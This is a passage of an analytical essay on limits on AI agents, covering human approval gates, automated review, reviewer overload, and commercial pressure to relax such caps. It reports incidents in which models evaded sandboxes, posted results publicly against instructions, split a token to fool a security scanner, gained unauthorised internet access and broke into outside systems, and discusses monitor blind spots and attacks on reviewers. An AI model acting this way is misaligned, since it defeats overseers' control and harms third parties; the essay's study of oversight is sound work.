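People do better in some studies than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independently funded study, 34 participants approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked about 60% of those. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

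Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since allowing an unrequested but welcome action is a proper use of the approval gate. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

For another 44 participants, a model screened the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten saved effort but did not make people noticeably stricter. Participants reported feeling very much in control under every design in the study, including one that blocked much less overreach, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that an approval step works.

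What the prompt shows seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
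| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence improved on the plain log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so its benefit is uncertain. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. People would probably catch fewer dangerous requests in real work, where such requests are much rarer. At 100 prompts a day, the short description would take a user about 27 minutes and the fullest display about 55.

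Approval prompts in commercial agents often give only a short description of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

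A clearer display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent had done. In the last study, 12 participants found errors faster with a new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sample was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by its users' confidence.

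An agent's errors are much easier to catch when they are visible. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. An approver has the harder task of catching errors that are not yet visible, because she must judge an action before it runs.

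### More work than reviewers can read

Approval can also weaken when there is too much to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

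Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and most of the extra work did not receive it.

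He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures would not detect security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The findings may also mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, so losing it would be less worrying. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so other firms may see a smaller shift.

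Reviewers elsewhere are under strain too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. Using AI to help with reviews may not relieve the strain enough. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Developers also don't make up for thinner reviews by watching the agents work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they seldom do so and mostly check the finished result, which is too late to stop an action they can't undo.

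Individual reviewers also seem to change with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of it in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the study had no direct measure of the agents' quality, so the reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code.

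Other data weaken the case that AI authorship itself leads to less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. The share of pull requests that a second person reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written code than for other code. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

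### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. If so, a good way to supervise agents would be to ask people for a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

The difference in refusal rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions. If a user objects to each decision with a probability of 3%, independently, the chance that she objects to something in a plan with 16 decisions is

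1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

She would then refuse 39% of plans without examining any part of them more closely than a single prompt. People also refuse plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. To find out whether people review plans better, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many of those steps people catch, as Anthropic did with single commands.

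Asking users to approve a plan probably still has some benefit. They see the plan before the work begins, when they still have their goal in mind and refusing wastes little work. The plan also shows how the steps fit together, which may make a harmful combination obvious even when no single request would reveal it.

However, approving a plan restrains an agent only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which one component writes a plan and passes it to another, which isn't forced to follow it. A plan can also be too vague, such as one to "tidy the customer database" that doesn't specify which records the agent will delete. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used a stricter arrangement, in which people reviewed the plan and could then approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, but this brings back the stream of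 prompts. As a compromise, software could compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent only when it departs from the plan.

### Which approvals are worth keeping

The evidence is strongest against asking a person to approve every routine action. People catch few of the dangerous actions, and the extra prompts may make them catch even fewer. But reducing the number of prompts won't solve the problem alone, since even the testers who saw the dangerous command early caught it only about 17% of the time.

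An automated reviewer can do most of the routine checking, but much depends on what happens after it blocks an action. Suppose agents attempt 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reports, automated review would block 89 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If its refusals were final, 11 dangerous actions would go ahead. If each refusal went to a person, and people approved 46% of the dangerous actions, as they did in the simulated day, about 41 more would go ahead, making 52. If people did all the reviewing and caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions, about 86 would go ahead. These rates come from different studies, so the totals are only illustrative, but they show how an easy override can undo much of the benefit of automated review.

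The software should therefore refuse the worst actions outright instead of asking for approval. Claude Code already treats sending private data outside the company this way. Its reviewer should never approve such an action, so a user who wants it has to run the command herself or switch to another mode, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "approve".

Human approval makes most sense for rare, high-stakes decisions, where the approver has time to check something outside the approval request. An accounts manager who approves two large payments a week, for example, can phone each supplier. None of these studies tested such an approver, so the case for relying on her is inferred from why other approvers failed. They had too many requests, too little information and nothing of their own to lose. Besides the payee and the amount, her screen should show the instruction that led to the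 payment and what will happen if she approves it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder might delete the files in it one by one. The study also warns that users may approve repeatedly out of fatigue rather than preference, so software shouldn't treat 20 quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

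### Does automated review still count as a cap?

Automated review lets an agent work longer without a person, which increases its autonomy, but the agent still can't carry out actions that the reviewer blocks. Automated review is therefore still a cap, but it is an approval gate only if blocked actions go to a person.

Replacing human approval with automated review may improve safety. A commentary on Mondaq argues that the most complex agents already work too fast and too opaquely for people to supervise directly, so machines should watch the agents and report to people. It also advises most companies not to use such agents for high-stakes work yet, because the monitoring technology isn't ready. But automated review works against pacing, because human approval slows agents down even when the approver never refuses anything, whereas a model answers almost at once. Anthropic reports that business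 customers who use automated review complete about 25% more pull requests, though these customers may have been more productive anyway.

Automated review can also fail for every customer at once, because they all share the reviewing model's blind spots, whereas one inattentive programmer puts her own company at risk. Attackers can search for those blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic says that strengthening the reviewer cut the share of these cases it missed from 12% to 7%, and that it then caught about half of the previously successful attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites an outside stress test in which automated review missed some actions when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A stronger agent might also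 learn which actions the reviewer lets through, so this kind of limit needs new tests whenever either model changes.

### A trial that would settle the matter

An outside group could answer most of the open questions by randomly assigning programmers to use different forms of approval in their normal jobs. One group would approve each of an agent's actions, and another would use automated review whose refusals were final. A third would make the final decision whenever the automated reviewer objected, and a fourth would approve plans, with software stopping any action outside them. The programmers would consent beforehand to a study in which dangerous requests might appear at any time, and the software would intercept those requests so that approving them did no damage.

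The planted requests would have to be rare. If a programmer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is planted, she would see a planted one about every 20 working days. Each group would need about 200 planted requests to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Around 70 programmers per group could provide that many in three months, though the study would need somewhat more programmers if the same people tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers should also plant dangerous steps in plans, count the legitimate work that each method blocks, and publish their analysis plan in advance.

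If programmers protecting their own systems still approved most of the dangerous requests, regulators would have little reason to accept approval of each action as a limit on agents. If the programmers caught 80%, the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment would probably be due to testers having nothing to lose, and replacing human approvers with a model would be much harder to justify.

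## Whether limits on agents would slow AI progress or only its use

A cap that makes agents wait for people slows the work that agents do. It may also slow the improvement of AI, but this is less certain. Developers use agents in their research, train new models by having them act as agents, and pay for some of this with revenue from customers who use agents. A cap could affect each of these, depending on whose agents it covers.

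### How waiting for people sets a pace

Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours and an agent two. Without approvals, the agent is 20 times as fast. If it must stop for approval 20 times, and each stop takes 15 minutes, the approvals add five hours. The task then takes seven hours, and the speed-up falls to about 5.7. If *H* is the person's time, *a* the agent's time, *n* the number of approvals and *w* the length of each, the speed-up is

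*H* / (*a* + *n* × *w*)

An agent that worked ten times faster would finish its part in 12 minutes, but the task would still take 5.2 hours, a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up cannot exceed 8 times because the approvals alone take five hours. As agents improve, the approvals therefore remove a larger share of the possible speed-up. Today's agent achieves 29% of the speed-up it would deliver without approvals, and the faster one would achieve only 4%.

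According to Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this to the company's own work. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

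A company could reduce the delay by grouping approvals. Suppose each 15-minute stop consists of a ten-minute wait for the approver and a five-minute review. If the agent submits its requests in groups of five, each group takes 35 minutes, and the four groups add 2 hours 20 minutes instead of five hours. The company could also split the task among sub-agents, or replace the 20 approvals with one long review.

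| Arrangement | Speed-up with today's agent | Speed-up with an agent ten times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 20 | 200 | No limit |
| 20 separate approvals | 5.7 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 20 separate approvals, work split evenly among four sub-agents | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Four groups of five approvals | 9.2 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| One review lasting an hour | 13.3 | 33.3 | 40 |

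Sub-agents help little because they shorten only the two hours the agent spends working. Grouping approval requests helps more, but it requires the agent to keep working while earlier requests are pending. The agent can easily do this when it is drafting documents, but it can't when its next step depends on a payment nobody has approved yet.

When a company runs agents in parallel on different tasks, requiring separate approvals ties the growth of their output to the number of people available to read their requests. Each task still takes seven hours, but the approver spends only 1 hour 40 minutes of that reading requests. In a 40-hour week she could handle 24 tasks, with four or five agents working at once, compared with fewer than six tasks for a single agent. To get more than 24 tasks done, the company would need another approver, even if the agents became faster.

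A cap that makes an agent wait for human approval slows it much only if reviewers read the requests. A reviewer who watched the queue and approved each request in two seconds without reading it would add only 40 seconds to a task that needed 20 approvals.

### Whose agents the cap covers

A rule that limited only customers' agents would not affect developers' internal use, which is already large. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday.

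A developer could not have people approve each action of so many agents. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Reviewing each one for five seconds would take about 1.4 million hours, the monthly work of roughly 8,700 full-time staff. Instead, the company uses software to check every action before it takes effect, and that software blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and Mint reports that about 50 of these reach a person. A workable cap on internal use would therefore have to reserve a small number of decisions for people, such as whether to start a large training run, or limit how many agents may run.

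A cap that applied only to customers' agents might speed up research for a while. If those agents spent more time waiting, they would use fewer chips, and the developer could use the spare chips for training.

Lower revenue would have the opposite effect. In the example, an employee who runs one agent and always has more work for it completes 20 tasks a week without approvals and 5.7 with them, so a developer that charges per task would lose 71% of its income from her. But she could restore most of that income by running several agents, and investors who expect large profits later may keep paying for training when sales disappoint. Lost revenue would probably take longest to slow research, and any estimate of its size is a guess.

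### How much AI research agents do

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and has full autonomy in none of it. The index describes how people and Claude divide the work, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

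In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Such work already involves some of the delay that a cap would impose, so a rule requiring a few approvals might slow OpenAI less than the 40-hour example suggests.

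Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if it was right, AI wouldn't improve four times as fast, because research also needs chips and time for experiments. Suppose agents can speed up the work that fills half of a development cycle, and the other half is waiting for training runs. Making the first half four times faster speeds up the whole cycle by

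1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

An internal cap that cut the fourfold gain to twofold would lower the overall speedup to about 1.33 times, so development would slow by a sixth. If agents can speed up 90% of the cycle, the same cap would slow development by about 41%. The effect of a cap on internal use depends heavily on the share of the cycle that agents can speed up, which nobody outside the companies knows.

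People who follow AI development closely disagree widely about how much more productive a developer's staff would have to become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what the company observes. The author is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that making staff five times faster would be enough. METR later found that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which fits the author's guess better than Anthropic's estimate, unless staff had become far more productive in the meantime.

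The clearest acceleration in AI progress on record came too early for coding agents to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The data stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show what agents have contributed since.

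### When developers restricted their own agents

Reinforcement learning often requires a model to use tools, run code and work through many steps. Limiting what agents may do during training therefore restricts the training itself, and can slow capability gains more directly than any rule on how customers use agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed such limits in 2026, after their models had acted outside the bounds set for them.

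OpenAI's earliest case concerned the use of a finished model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to some staff and saw behaviour that its tests had missed. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had been told to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already copied the method, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. In another task, the model split a login token into two fragments so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise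 it.

OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that seemed acceptable alone had added up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work until the user has examined it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how long the withdrawal lasted or how many situations it replayed, so outsiders can't judge how strong its grounds were for restoring access.

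On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service that ran code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a developer with no spare chips could do about a sixth less of that work. Smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

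The best evidence on whether such limits slow research comes from the following week. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because early tests suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

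A chip moved from Astra to an older model may contribute less to the next frontier model, so the frontier could have slowed by more than 2%. The figures also cover only one week at one company. Still, they suggest that a limit on one model or one kind of agent may not slow a developer's research in proportion. To achieve a proportional slowdown, a regulator would have to restrict total computing power or cover every model that could use it.

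The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the error to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which fits better with 20 September. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate across the barriers meant to separate them.

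OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training, and resumed both training and internal use on the same day. It decided by itself when its systems were safe enough to restart, and announced the changes and the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

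Anthropic's restrictions ended more gradually. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused the riskier environments in which its unreleased models practise tasks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The pause lasted several weeks, while staff built software to detect models trying to escape. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the detector.

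In April, well before those incidents came to light, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams returned to their old work only after meeting strict criteria.

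*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that neither company stopped altogether, and considers Anthropic's pause in training more important, and plausibly much more expensive, than its pause in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of task agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, halting all progress for 25 days would have prevented about 17% growth in that length. The real effect must have been smaller, since other research went on.

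A pause made for safety may be better judged by its results than by its length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or not, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that standard, whether 11 days or three months was long enough would depend on whether the repairs worked.

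### What happens when a cap is lifted

Critics object that a cap that does little to slow research builds up a deployment overhang, which a company or government could release all at once. In the approval example, lifting the cap today would raise the agent's speed-up from 5.7 to 20, a factor of 3.5. If the company waited until the agent was ten times faster, lifting the cap would raise the speed-up from 7.7 to 200, a factor of 26. Staff who had never seen the agent work alone would then have to deal with its mistakes at 26 times the old pace.

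OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the objection. The company's pre-release tests missed behaviour that appeared only when staff used the model for long periods. A strict cap limiting the model to short tasks would have prevented those failures, but OpenAI would not have learned about them until it lifted the cap.

Supporters of caps reply that people can relax a cap in stages, pausing after each to look for new kinds of failure. The size of the stages matters. Suppose the company removes five of the faster agent's 20 approvals at a time. Its speed-up rises from 7.7 to 10.1, then to 14.8 and 27.6, and the last stage takes it to 200. Removing half of the remaining approvals each time would spread the change more evenly, since each halving roughly doubles the speed-up at first. Removing the last few approvals raises the speed-up the most, so a careful company would do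 it for a few kinds of work at a time.

Stages also have to keep up with the models. Suppose each stage doubles the length of work an agent may do alone, and a new stage comes every six months. At METR's doubling rate, the length of task a model can finish would grow about 3.2 times between stages, so the overhang would grow by about 60% each time. The cap would loosen at each stage but still fall further behind what the models could do. To close the gap, the company would have to relax the cap faster than the evidence came in, or someone would have to slow the development of the models as well.

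The 2026 cases show that developers can loosen limits on agents in stages. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model for a limited group, with a monitor in place, and Anthropic reopened its training environments as each one met the conditions set for it. But these restrictions lasted only weeks, so little overhang could build up. No company has yet relaxed a cap that stayed in place for years while models improved.

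### Measuring the effect

OpenAI already records much of what an outside researcher would need, including how long its agents run, how many experiments each researcher performs and how often agents succeed. A developer could measure the effect of a cap on internal use by randomly assigning comparable research projects to different rules. Some teams would rely on automated monitoring alone, others would approve each agent's plan, and the rest would approve individual actions. If the teams approving individual actions completed 5% fewer experiments than those relying on monitoring alone, such a cap would be a weak way to slow research. If they completed half as many, approvals alone could slow a laboratory considerably.

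Fewer experiments don't necessarily mean slower progress, because the teams might drop only the least useful ones, so developers would also have to report how much computation they needed each quarter to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount fell more slowly after a company restricted its research agents, and rivals without the restriction saw no such change, the restriction would probably be the cause. Reports of chip use for every class of model, before and after each restriction, would show whether the substitution at OpenAI was typical.

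Companies may not want to publish such figures, which would help their competitors. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are to have access comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They could compare the figures privately and publish only the size of the slowdown. Measuring how a cap on customers affects investment would be harder, since it would take years of sales and spending records from companies whose customers faced different rules.

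## Whether limits hold under commercial pressure

A limit that makes agents wait slows work, so every company that keeps one has a reason to loosen it. People argued about this pressure in theory long before companies sold agents. Since then, the makers of programming agents have changed their products' settings often enough to provide some evidence about it.

### Why competition favours agents that don't wait

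*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) makes the classic argument that such limits won't last. It responds to a proposal to confine AI to giving information and leave every action to people. Gwern expects agents to replace such tools wherever the two compete, because as the AI gets faster, the human step increasingly limits the overall speed (Amdahl's law). High-frequency trading firms keep few people in the loop because a firm that waited for them would fall far behind a rival that didn't. Gwern thinks this explains why staff at one such firm, Knight Capital, struggled to intervene before its losses mounted. Knight bore those losses itself, so the case also shows why a firm might want more human control.

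Gwern also expects people to become less useful for checking AI's work. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Once that happens, a firm would remove the person to improve quality, even if speed didn't matter. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers fits this pattern, since automated review caught hardly any additional dangerous commands when the testers were added.

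He also argues that agents can learn better than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, run its own experiments and decide how long to work on a problem, while a tool learns from whatever people give it. An agent can also behave like a tool by not acting, so with enough data to learn when to hold back, it should never do worse. If he is right, a developer that refused to build agents would fall behind in intelligence as well as in sales, which is a problem for proposals such as the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues. But he compares the best performance each system could reach, and leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes could do while it learns. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simpler reason to expect agents: developers build them because users want them and they make business sense.

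Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He doesn't estimate the strength of this pressure, which varies a great deal. A one-second delay ruins a high-frequency trader, while an accounts department that pays two large bills a week loses almost nothing by phoning the suppliers before paying.

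### Why firms might keep control anyway

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view of where the market leads. They predict that firms will keep people in control mainly for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors "to make business sense". They also give speed less weight than Gwern does. In their view, few jobs need superhuman speed, and where one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

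Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him, however, about requiring a person to approve every action. They write that this removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the person approves actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They expect other kinds of control to survive, including audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They are therefore much more optimistic about limits on an agent's authority than about approval gates.

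Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always reward safety. Firms running garment factories, steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants cut safety to compete. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this happened because the firms didn't pay for the harm they caused, and that it ended once regulation made them pay. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and prepared to close. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

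The self-driving car example covers only four companies (the fourth, Tesla, faces lawsuits). It also supports regulation at least as much as it supports the market, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence. Car crashes are public, but if an agent leaks a customer list or gradually fills a program with security holes, buyers may never learn which supplier was careless. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they concede that AI's benefits could be large enough to make it an exception to the usual pattern.

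### A choice between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same bookkeeping service, and both require a person to approve their agents' larger payments. Each earns $3 million a year. If one firm drops the requirement, it can work faster and charge less. It then earns $4 million, while its rival loses customers and earns $1 million. If both drop it, both charge less but neither wins customers from the other, so each earns $2 million.

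A firm that relaxes the cap may also have to compensate outsiders for its agents' mistakes. Let *L* be its expected liability in millions of dollars a year, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. For simplicity, assume that a firm that keeps the cap has no such liability.

| A firm's yearly profit ($ million) | Rival keeps the cap | Rival relaxes the cap |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the cap | 3 | 1 |
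| It relaxes the cap | 4 − *L* | 2 − *L* |

Relaxing the cap earns a firm an extra $1 million minus *L*, whatever its rival does. If *L* is below $1 million, each firm therefore has a reason to relax the cap, but both end up with less money than if they had kept it. If *L* is above $1 million, each firm earns more by keeping the cap.

A liability that is too small reduces firms' earnings but doesn't stop them from relaxing the cap. If a firm that relaxes its cap has a 5% chance each year of paying $10 million, *L* is 0.5. Both firms still relax, and each earns $1.5 million instead of $2 million. If the payment is $30 million, *L* is 1.5, and both firms keep the cap and earn $3 million each.

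Gwern expects the gain from relaxing the cap to grow as agents get faster. If the gain rose from $1 million to $2 million, an expected liability of $1.5 million would no longer deter a firm from relaxing the cap. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless firms to lose money through their agents' errors, which would shrink the gain and might turn it into a loss. Firms also have to guess *L*, and one that has never had a serious accident will probably guess too low.

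The example allows only two choices. Makers of programming agents found another, which was to replace the person with a cheaper check.

### How users loosen their own limits

According to Anthropic, Claude Code originally asked permission by default for every file the agent wrote and every shell command it ran. A user who tired of the prompts could click "don't ask again", write a rule that lets commands of a certain form run without a prompt, or start the program in a mode that skips all the checks.

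Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It says that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules for a whole programming language, such as allowing any command that starts with "python". A user might write that rule to run a harmless test, but a Python program can delete or upload files, so the rule permits almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of all users who let the agent do almost anything could therefore be 48%, which is nearly everyone who wrote a rule, or about a quarter.

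The company also found that 62% of users had at least once bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The 62% is weak evidence of users' habits because it includes people who did either only once. The 25% is better evidence of normal practice, although a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

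People who still saw prompts approved more of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March and 97% by August. The agent may have improved, or allow-rules may have changed which requests reached a person, so the increase doesn't prove that users became less careful.

OpenAI saw the same drift with Codex, its programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox and asks for approval before it does anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with "python". One employee had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no checks.

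Competition between firms can't fully explain any of this. A programmer may click "don't ask again" just to get on with her work, even without a rival. The liability in the two-firm example would affect her only if her employer found out about the setting and told her to change it.

### How the defaults have moved

A developer's choice of default matters more than one user's allow-rule, because it applies to everyone who never opens the settings. Anthropic released automated review for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026 and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic stopped charging these customers for the extra computation the reviewer uses. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the same plans would also switch to it by default the following week. Users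 who had set a different default kept it, though some would be prompted to switch.

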